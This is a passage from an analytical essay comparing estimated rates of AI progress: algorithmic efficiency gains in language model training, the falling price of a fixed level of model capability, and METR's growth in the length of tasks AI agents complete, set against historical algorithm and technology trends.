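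This method needs a test that stays useful for years, and few do. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test, and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. Ho and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to language models of very different sizes and abilities. They started from a scaling law, a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

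L = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants to be fitted. To represent progress, the formula uses effective values of N and D that grow exponentially with the year of publication, as if better methods gave every new model extra parameters and text.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the amount of data (D), so the exponential rate of improvement (k) for compute is the sum of the rates for parameters and data. For example, if better methods double the effective parameters every 24 months and the effective data every 12 months, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8 months.

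The real data also gave a halving time of eight months. The published 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or a k between 0.59 and 1.66 around the central 1.04. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives nearly the same range, 2× to 6× a year, based on a single 2024 study. But the published interval is probably too narrow. Anson Ho's February 2026 evidence review for Epoch AI gives 1.5× to 64× a year for his own study after an update to the data, which is close to the interval of 2 to 22 months quoted earlier.

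The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods. Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the estimate much too high or too low, and Ho calls the argument a potentially devastating rebuttal. Ho accepts that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. The factor of nine must apply to k, because dividing 2.8× a year by nine would mean that algorithms got worse. A ninth of 1.04 is 0.12, which is below the median of the thirty MIT domains.

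### Faster estimates for recent models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), another paper led by Ho, gets around the short life of tests by linking many of them into one capability score. It then assumes that a model's score is

score = s·ln F + b

where F is training compute, s is the gain in score from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find s, the researchers compared models of different sizes within a family that Meta had trained in the same way, so that only compute differed. The average over three families was 0.168. With s fixed, they could calculate b for other models, and it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones.

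If b rises by 0.297, ln F can fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, without changing the score. The improvement rate k is therefore 1.77, which means the compute needed falls about sixfold a year.

The weak point is s, which is estimated from twelve models. The first two Llama families imply gains of 5× and 4× a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20×. Extra compute helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so the formula attributes more of the general progress to better methods. Including confidence intervals, the estimates range from 1× to 50× a year.

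Rates for recent models are even higher when performance is held fixed. In one of the analyses that the Epoch AI review lists, the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16× a year between 2023 and 2025. A weighted average over the same set of scores is close to 60×. These figures measure catch-up, or how quickly someone can match an existing model with less compute. Catching up is easier than being first because a follower knows that the goal is achievable and can often train on the leading model's output, a technique called distillation. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's ability for 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute spent on the larger model.

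The estimate stays high without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, with the weighted average falling from 57× to 44× and the median remaining at 16×. One critic had argued that these two inefficient models drove the high estimate. Their developers, the critic said, had used huge amounts of compute to make up for mediocre methods, so any ordinary model that later matched them would look like a breakthrough. The critic has withdrawn the claim.

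The critic is still right that the method is erratic. The rate ranges from 2× to 30,000× a year, depending on the score chosen. Ho gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold monthly gain continued for a year, the total gain would be 240-million-fold.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, help to explain why record-setting models give such high rates. They separated progress shared by all developers from the advantages of particular companies by fitting test scores for 809 language models to training compute, release period and developer. Shared progress was 7.5× between the first period, centred on early 2023, and the last, centred on late 2024. The midpoints are about 1.6 years apart, so k was roughly 1.2,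 or 3.5× a year. On a mathematics test, shared progress was 11×.

Differences between individual models were far larger. Even after allowing for the date and the developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th, a gap equal to about three years of shared progress. Searching for the smallest model that reaches a given score therefore selects unusually efficient models, as well as models made for that kind of test. Among major developers, the least compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold in just over two years. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold, which implies a k of around 4, as high as the top catch-up estimate.

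A record for training compute can leave out the compute behind a borrowed model, whereas a record for motors or batteries includes everything in the product. This weakens the case for comparing the catch-up rates with the MIT group's rates, even though that group also fits its rates to record-setters.

Ho's own best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he warns that this might change from one day to the next. The guess includes gains from post-training, when developers refine a model after its initial training on text, for instance to make it reason before answering. He is confident that the rate is at least several-fold because different methods agree and because of examples such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which does much better than GPT-3 on a general knowledge test with the same training compute. That improvement implies gains of 2× to 5× a year.

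He also sees a problem with the figure of 10× a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model should be about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are not very different. He considers two explanations: some methods help more as models get larger, and much of the gain comes from better data.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the gains by training small language models with and without each improvement and comparing the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made little difference. An older way of encoding word positions needed 44% more compute than a newer one, and an older activation function needed 17% more. Different schedules for the learning rate changed the compute needed by less than 5%.

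They also couldn't simply multiply the gains together. The product of the individual improvements, including the change of network design, was 21.7×, but the actual gain from all of them was 7.9×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which would run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't suit each other. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates each part's contribution.

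Adding generous estimates for changes that were not tested, such as better data, gives an efficiency gain of about 76× for small models. This is far below the 22,000× attributed to the study by Ho and colleagues for 2012 to 2023.

The likely reason is that the most important change, replacing LSTMs with transformers, helps large models more than small ones. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one word at a time and was the standard design for language models before 2017. According to the Epoch AI review, the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues found that a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The revised version reports similar gaps, 7.9 and 29 times, at two levels of loss.

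The gap widens because the two designs follow different power laws. Excluding the part that no model can eliminate, the loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. To match the transformer's loss, the LSTM needs compute proportional to the transformer's raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39, so the transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39. A thirtyfold increase in compute should multiply that advantage by 3.8, close to the observed rise from 6.3× to 26×.

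A second change, known as Chinchilla scaling, also improved efficiency more in large models than in small ones, where the gain was slight. Until 2022, developers followed a rule that made large models too big for the amount of text they trained on. Chinchilla scaling instead increases parameters and text in equal proportion.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these patterns to the compute of leading models in 2023.

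| Change | Gain by 2023 |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352× |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total implies 2.1× a year, or a k of 0.74, slightly lower than the 2.23× in the first version. The total is sensitive to small errors because the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the result applies to runs at least 100,000 times as large. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction moves the total from 485× to 35,860×, or k from 0.56 to 0.95. That range assumes the fitted curves are right at the scale of the experiments, and a looser assumption gives a much wider range.

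If this account is right, part of what looks like steady invention comes from rising budgets. If developers stopped inventing and trained the same modern transformer with more compute each year, its efficiency would still appear to rise by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer. The measured rate depends on which older method is used as the baseline.

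The historical data are not enough to determine how much of the gain depends on scale. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their formula in which the exponents changed over time, and these fitted the data almost as well as the version they chose. Because compute and methods improved together, a steady yearly gain and a gain that grows with compute would produce nearly the same data.

Small developers would have seen much slower progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP was perhaps 20× between 2012 and 2023 (k = 0.27), which is slower than Moore's law.

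### How much comes from better data

The other explanation is that developers have improved the training text more than the methods. Beren Millidge argues for this in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Developers trained early language models on raw web pages, but they train current ones on filtered text and on material that other models generated for training. Companies also pay heavily for data. Ho notes that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion.

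*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the gains from newer training text with those from newer training recipes. Patel and Han took one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

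Here too, the gains don't multiply. Multiplying 12× by 3.7× gives 44×, but moving from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 improved efficiency by only about 15× over six years, or 1.57× a year (k = 0.45).

The rate is low partly because the models were small and the researchers used only public recipes and text. Scale could also change the balance between data and methods. Poor text wastes more of a small model's limited capacity, so careful filtering may matter less for large models. Patel and Han add that many new methods made large training runs possible by keeping them stable or fitting them into memory. Such methods are valuable even if they save no compute on runs that were already possible.

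Steven Byrnes reaches a similarly low estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026). He thinks better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer, have contributed less than 10× since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a roughly 600-fold fall. Byrnes suggests one way to divide this fall among its causes.

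| Source of the saving | Factor | Contribution to k |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 0.30 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 0.26 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 0.23 |
| Tuning the software to the hardware | 2.5 | 0.13 |
| Total | 600 | 0.91 |

Although the total is a fact about two models, its division is an informed guess by someone who says he has no experience training language models. Without the cheaper hardware, k is 0.66, between the 0.45 from Patel and Han's experiments and the 0.74 from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

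Byrnes also warns against counting gains twice. Suppose a developer's chips run at 60% of their peak speed, a larger cluster lowers this to 40%, and engineers then restore it to 60%. The engineers might call this a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms, but anyone who calculates compute from the number of chips has already counted it. Byrnes suspects that such double counting inflates the estimate of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was rising about 4× a year. At that rate, it would rise about 16,000-fold in seven years.

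Neither explanation is complete. Ho thinks better data explains the past year well, because models kept improving without much growth in training compute, and gains from scale can't account for that. But some of the studies that found the fastest rates tried to exclude distilled models. The division between the two explanations matters less for comparing AI with other technologies than for predicting where progress will come from. Better data is a real improvement in performance per unit of compute, much as better steel is a real improvement in engines.

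The estimates follow a pattern when sorted by rate.

| Estimate | Period | Annual factor | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, training experiments | 2019–2025 | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) | 0.45 |
| OpenAI, matching AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 0.54 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated experiments | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 0.74 |
| Ho and colleagues, statistical model | 2012–2023 | 2.8 (1.8–5.3) | 1.04 |
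| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 2022–2025 | about 3.5 | 1.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | recent frontier models | 6 (1–50) | 1.77 |
| Ho's best guess, including post-training | current | 10 (2–50) | 2.30 |
| Catch-up, least compute for a given score | 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2.8–4.1 |

Controlled experiments give lower rates than comparisons of record-setting models. The experiments leave out unpublished methods and most of the advantages of scale, so their rates are probably too low for leading developers. The catch-up rates include distillation and models built to do well on tests, so they overstate how fast training methods improve. The higher rates for more recent periods aren't good evidence of acceleration, because the recent studies use different methods and more often include post-training.

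The 1.04 from Ho and colleagues is the most suitable figure for a ranking because it covers eleven years, applies one definition throughout, and draws on hundreds of models rather than a few record-setting ones. A range of 0.45 to 2.30 fairly reflects the disagreement.

### How fast older algorithms improved

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. In most of these domains, better algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware did. If hardware improved at the pace of Moore's law (k = 0.35), the algorithms improved at a k of roughly 0.17 to 0.35.

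Her most detailed data come from competitions in Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The organizers reused some problems from one competition to the next, so Grace could compare the best times two years apart on similar machines. Times fell faster for harder problems, by 24% a year (k = 0.27) for those that had originally taken more than 100 seconds, compared with 9% a year (k = 0.09) for those that had taken less than a second. Progress in AI also looks faster on larger tasks.

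Some planning algorithms improved much faster. The time needed to solve one production-planning problem roughly halved every year between 1988 and 2003, a k of about 0.7. Grace warns that people tend to report such cases because they are impressive. She trusts competitions more than examples chosen afterwards, and the surveys of SAT in which the problems were chosen in hindsight do show faster progress than the competitions.

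Fast progress can also end. Ho and colleagues describe two studies of linear programming, a standard method for finding the cheapest or most profitable plan within a set of limits. One found that successive versions of a leading program became more than 1,000 times as fast between 1988 and 1995, a k of about 1.0, which matches Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models. The other compared programs from around 2001 and 2020 and found that better algorithms contributed only a 9× gain, a k of about 0.12, while hardware contributed 20×.

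Because such cases can't show what is typical, Sherry and Thompson (2021) collected as many algorithms as they could for *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They grouped algorithms that solve the same problem into families, which gave them 113 families, and could calculate rates of improvement for 110.

Progress is measured here by how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the size of the problem, n. For example, the first algorithm for finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum, from 1977, took about n³ steps. Better ones soon took n², then n log n, and in 1982 n steps. For a list of a million numbers, going from n³ to n cuts the number of steps by a factor of a trillion. The growth can't be slower than n, because any algorithm has to read the whole list. The exponential rate of improvement, k, averages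 0.66 per year over the 42 years to 2019, even though all the progress took place in the first five.

The gain from a better algorithm depends on the size of the problem, because each improvement changes how the work grows with that size. For finding the nearest neighbour of a point in a dataset, the gain is 15× with 100 points and about 4 million× with 100 million.

| Problem size n | Median growth per year | k | Share of families faster than hardware |
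|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 0.06 | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 0.14 | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 0.25 | 43% |

These percentages are ordinary yearly growth rates, unlike those in the MIT technology papers. The median algorithm family improves faster than hardware only when the problem size n reaches about a trillion.

Improvement rates varied enormously around the median. Just under half of the families barely improved at any size, either because they were already as good as they could be, because the problems remained intractable, or because few people worked on them. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year (k above 2.4). Most of these began with an algorithm whose number of steps grew exponentially with n and later got one whose number of steps grew much more slowly, which made previously impossible problems routine to solve.

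The survey covers only algorithms that give exact answers, and it measures their performance in the worst case rather than the typical one. It leaves out improvements that cut the work by a constant factor without changing how the work grows with the size of the problem. This makes it stricter than the AI studies, which count any saving of compute. Most of the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested would not count under the survey's rules, but the transformer arguably would, because it changed the exponent.

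### Whether AI algorithms are unusual

AI's training methods have improved much faster than a typical algorithm, but many algorithms have improved faster still. A k of 1.04 is several times the median algorithm family's rate, even for problems with a billion inputs. It is also well above the usual rate for hardware, which 30 to 43% of families exceed on large problems, but less than half the rate of the fastest 14% of families. Even Ho's best guess of 10× a year, a k of 2.30, falls just short of that group, and only the catch-up rates would put AI in it.

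The comparison with the median favors AI in two ways. First, language models attract attention because they improved so much, whereas Sherry and Thompson included every algorithm family described as important in a textbook, and many of those had little room left to improve. Second, leading models train on trillions of words or word fragments, and at around a trillion inputs the median older algorithm improved about as fast as hardware. The analogy is loose, because words in a training set aren't equivalent to items in a sorting problem, but it suggests that part of AI's lead comes from measuring it at a size where algorithms in general improve quickly.

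AI may have improved in the same way as older algorithms, which advanced in rare large jumps. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of AI's algorithmic progress to two changes whose benefits grew as models got larger. If they are right, the smooth exponential in the data comes mainly from the steady growth of compute.

Progress in hardware and algorithms may be linked more generally. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, Robin Hanson suggests that the two improve at similar rates because people always have more ideas for algorithms than they can test, and better hardware lets them find more of the good ones. AI fits this explanation well, since researchers can't discover that a method works best at large scale until they can afford to train a large model. If Hanson is right, unusually fast growth in computing budgets would be enough to make AI's algorithms improve faster than most,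 even if the algorithms themselves were not exceptional.

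## The falling price of a fixed level of AI capability

Algorithmic efficiency concerns the cost of training a model, but users pay for running it. Developers charge them by the token, which is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. Estimates of how fast the price of a fixed level of ability is falling range from less than 2× to 900× a year, or k values from about 0.5 to 6.8. They differ mainly because they measure the prices of different things and start from different dates.

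### Turning a test score into a rate

To measure how fast the price falls, researchers usually choose a score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. They go through the models in order of release and keep each one that reaches the score at a lower price than any earlier model that reached it. They then fit a straight line to the logarithms of those prices. Adamczewski (2025) did this with six benchmarks for Epoch AI in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*.

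One of the six is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. The table starts with OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored 33%, and lists each later model that matched or beat that score at a record-low price. Prices are per million tokens, with three input tokens for every output token.

| Date | Model | Score | Price | ln(price) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | 3.62 |
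| November 6, 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | 2.71 |
| February 26, 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | 1.79 |
| March 4, 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | −0.69 |
| May 10, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | −2.04 |
| December 13, 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | −2.12 |

The fitted line gives a k of about 3.7, which means the price fell about 40-fold a year. Using only the first and last prices gives a k of 3.3, or 27-fold a year. The price fell unevenly, with two thirds of the drop, on a logarithmic scale, coming in the eleven weeks between Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The lowest price then barely changed for seven months.

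The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI had no GPQA result for the original GPT-4 and assumed it scored the same as a version released three months later. When two organizations tested the same models, their scores differed by 2.9 percentage points on average, so Claude 3 Haiku could easily have missed the cutoff.

Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9× and 900× a year across 21 combinations of benchmark and score, with a median of 50× (k = 3.9). The 900× rate is for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and is based on four models released within seven months. Without the last of them, Microsoft's small model Phi 4, the rate would be about 30×. Phi 4's price is also the final data point in nine of the 21 trends, so the trends are far from independent.

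When Epoch AI excluded models released before 2024, the median rate of price decline rose to 200× a year. Epoch took this as a sign that prices were falling faster than before, but warned that the fastest rates might not last. Later studies have found much lower rates.

### Price per token and price per completed task

Epoch AI left out reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. These models use so many tokens that one with a lower price per token can cost more per question. For the models Epoch AI included, the price per token and the cost of running the whole test fell at similar rates. Among the six trends it checked, the largest gap was a 400× yearly fall in the price per token compared with a 200× yearly fall in the cost per test.

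The price per token and the price of a fixed result can also move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. To answer about 27% of the questions correctly, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million in December. The total cost fell by less, about threefold, because each token cost nearly three times as much. At that rate, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year, a k of 1.6.

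An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of input tokens was falling almost twice as fast as the price of output tokens. Output makes up most of the cost of reasoning models, so the usual average, which weights input to output three to one, overstates how fast these models are getting cheaper.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) instead priced whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged, using archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted one equation, covering all scores, that predicts the logarithm of the cost from the date and the model's score. Their main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

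On GPQA Diamond, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for repairing real software was a factor of 4.7 a year, but with only 13 data points, its interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost might not have fallen at all.

These rates apply to scores that some model has already reached. The cost of running the best model available rose 3× to 18× a year over the same period, because each new record required much more computation. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score requires a hundred times as much inference, the best result costs ten times as much.

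### The newest estimate

Roodman reported in September 2026 that prices fell 13× a year across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. This estimate is also based on the price of a completed task. For each score, Roodman finds the cheapest combination of model and amount of reasoning that achieves it. Prices fell 7× to 10× a year for games and 16× to 19× for mathematics.

Roodman and Bye give the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, which cost $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 model in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. The price fell by a factor of more than 80 a year, compared with the average of 13.

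The difference is largely due to timing. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached score falls 75× a year at first (k = 4.3), but only 4.7× a year (k = 1.5) two years later. An average over many scores therefore depends on how many of them were reached recently.

Gundlach and colleagues' results fit this pattern. When they divided models into bands by GPQA Diamond score, the cost fell 31× a year in the highest band, where most scores are recent, and 1.7× a year in the lowest. They also suggest another explanation, that developers have found more ways to cut the cost of highly capable models, for example by activating only part of the network for each token.

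### The average price of AI

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how fast AI is getting cheaper across the whole market, using 21,024 list prices and benchmark scores for 782 models. The estimated rate varies greatly depending on how the study adjusts for quality.

A matched-model index follows each model's price from month to month. It fell by only 0.07 a year in logarithms between January 2025 and July 2026, because developers rarely change the price of a model once it is on sale. They usually release a better model at a similar price instead. A hedonic index captures this improvement by estimating how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, then calculating how prices changed at a constant level of capability.

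Zhu's hedonic index, which adjusts prices for capability, fell 1.7× a year (k = 0.51, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.89). The average model on sale became more expensive, which lowered k by 0.07, but gains in capability raised it by 0.58. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

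Zhu's rate is about a fifth of Roodman's, partly because Zhu measured the price per token, which misses any saving from models that need fewer tokens. Zhu also tried to build a per-task index but could not tell from the data whether it rose or fell. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the data included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman's study. Zhu's lower rate therefore doesn't refute the figure of 13× a year, which remains untested.

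*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), another market-wide study, found that prices halved every 1.10 years for cheap models (k = 0.63) and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones (k = 0.45). It found no clear trend for flagships, where the date explained only 3% of the variation in price.

Du's rates are unsuitable for ranking because Du defines the model tiers by price, not capability. A cheap model costs less than $0.50 per million input tokens, and a flagship costs more than $5. If a flagship's successor offers the same ability for $2, it counts as a mid-tier model, and the saving is left out of the flagship trend. Du also applies the tiers inconsistently. The definitions list GPT-4, at $30, as a flagship, but the mid-tier trend starts with it.

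| Estimate | What it prices | Annual factor | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens, cheapest model at a fixed score | 50 (9–900) | 3.9 |
| Roodman | Tasks, cheapest route to a fixed score | 13 | 2.54 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | Benchmark runs | 11.7 | 2.46 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science | Benchmark runs | 5.3 | 1.67 |
| Du, cheap models | Input tokens, quality not fixed | 1.9 | 0.63 |
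| Zhu, hedonic | Tokens, whole market at constant capability | 1.7 | 0.51 |
| Zhu, matched-model | Tokens, each model's own price | 1.07 | 0.07 |

### Why the cheapest route falls so fast

The first developer to reach a level of capability can charge a premium until competitors catch up. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, an early reasoning model, before DeepSeek released R1 at $0.55. Du argues that the original price must have reflected market power, since no company could profitably charge $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. DeepSeek's design might have been more efficient, but even then the size of the price drop depends on how much of OpenAI's price was margin.

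Gundlach and colleagues try to remove this effect by looking only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so its price should be close to the cost of running it. They then divide the fall in price by the improvement in hardware and treat what remains as algorithmic progress.

| Source of the fall | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
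|---|---|---|
| Competition (all models ÷ open-weight models) | 1.15× | 2.5× |
| Hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The hardware factor is slightly too high because it is based on reading Epoch AI's estimate, that performance per dollar improves 30% a year, as a 30% fall in cost. A 30% improvement cuts cost by only 23%. Dividing by 1.30 instead leaves about 3.6× for algorithms.

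The split between competition and technology is less certain. Developers of closed models may have found savings that open models lack, and the calculation would attribute those savings to competition. The result also depends on choosing the best-value models. When all open-weight models are included, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than expected from hardware progress alone.

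Companies might also be selling below cost. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, points out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so subsidies to users may explain some of the fall in price. This probably affects the prices of open-weight models less, because the companies that host those models don't have to recover the cost of training them.

The cheapest model to reach a given benchmark score is more likely than most models to have a score that overstates its general ability. Epoch AI notes that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks but seem more brittle overall. Test questions can also end up in a model's training data.

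Zhu looked for signs of contamination by checking whether newer models did better on some benchmarks than their general capability would predict. Six of the nine benchmarks that the study could check showed this pattern. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it lowered k from 0.51 to 0.34 by the main method and from 0.89 to 0.38 by another. This is possible because a hedonic index also depends on how far apart models are on the capability scale. The average capability of the models on sale rose by about as much with or without the six benchmarks, but removing them lowered the estimated price of extra capability by a quarter under the main method and by about half under the other, so the same gain counted for less. The drop in the main estimate is within its margin of error, so contamination might matter less than the second method suggests.

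Picking the cheapest model could also exaggerate the price decline as more models become available, because the lowest of many prices tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. In January 2025, 14 models in Zhu's data exceeded that month's median capability, and by July 2026, 268 exceeded the same level. Yet the lowest price among them fell at a k of only 0.46, no faster than the hedonic index. With the cutoff at the 75th percentile, k was 0.84. Choosing the lowest price therefore doesn't explain Roodman's much higher rate, and the age of the capability again seems to matter.

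### Which rate to rank

The older cost series mostly track the unit cost of one product, such as a kilogram of polyethylene or a kilowatt-hour. The closest equivalent for AI is the matched-model index, whose k of 0.07 equals the median in Farmer and Lafond's table. That comparison is misleading because polyethylene stays much the same, so progress in making it lowers its price, while progress in AI appears mainly in new models.

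Tracking the lowest price of a fixed score is closer to the MIT group's approach, which also follows the best result across a whole technology. Dividing a score by dollars doesn't give a sound measure of performance per dollar, because 80% on a test isn't twice the ability of 40%. Holding the score constant avoids this problem.

The starting date is harder to match. An AI series typically begins on the day a capability first goes on sale, when it is most expensive, and lasts two or three years. Most of the older series cover decades, so an early price drop affects their average less. Suppose a product first sells for three times its cost, and competition then removes the whole margin. That drop adds 0.04 a year to k over 30 years, but 0.66 a year over the 20 months that Gundlach and colleagues studied.

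The most suitable figure for the ranking is therefore their rate for open-weight models before the hardware adjustment, which is 4.6× a year on science and 4.7× on mathematics, or a k of about 1.53. It is based on the price of completed work and excludes most of the fall in margins. It includes the gains from better chips, just as the rate for solar panels includes cheaper silicon. It also matches the 4.7× a year that Roodman and Bye find once a capability has been on sale for two years, though some of that agreement must be luck, because the 90% intervals for the open-weight rates run from about 2× to 11×.

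The 1.53 estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, since it still relies on benchmarks and on the best-value models. Zhu's 0.51 and Roodman's 2.54 are reasonable low and high estimates. The 3× a year for algorithms shouldn't be ranked separately, because it is already part of the 1.53.

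## The length of tasks AI agents can complete

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures how fast the best models are becoming more able, which falling prices for a fixed ability don't show. Its measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent has an even chance of completing. (An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a code editor.) METR's researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). By METR's figures of January 2026, the horizon grew 3.6× a year over the full record, which starts in 2019, and 6.9× a year from 2023 onwards. The corresponding k values, 1.29 and 1.94, are higher than any measured rate in the older datasets, if they are rates of the same kind.

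### From working times to a time horizon

METR first times people on self-contained tasks that a program can score. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR had no valid timings for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's value instead.

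Each agent then attempts every task about six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length in minutes, α measures the agent's ability, and β measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

Suppose β is 0.7, which means doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. An agent with an α of 4.9 has a 50% horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes. Its odds of success are two to one on a 64-minute task and four to one on a 32-minute task, so its 80% horizon is 32 minutes. If all agents had the same β, the 80% horizon would always be a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the two would grow at the same rate. METR finds that the trends in the two horizons are very similar.

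A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

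The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives k. The earlier steps don't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially.

### How fast the horizon has grown

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the original 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, 11 of them state of the art. It did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the new trend over the full record uses the old estimates for those three.

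| Period | Task suite | Doubling time in days (interval) | Annual factor | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 1.0 | 196 (162–223) | 3.6 | 1.29 |
| Since 2019 | 1.1, with three older estimates | 197 | 3.6 | 1.29 |
| Since 2023 | 1.0 | 165 (129–211) | 4.6 | 1.53 |
| Since 2023 | 1.1 | 131 (107–161) | 6.9 | 1.94 |
| Since 2024 | 1.0 | 109 | 10 | 2.32 |
| Since 2024 | 1.1 | 89 | 17 | 2.86 |

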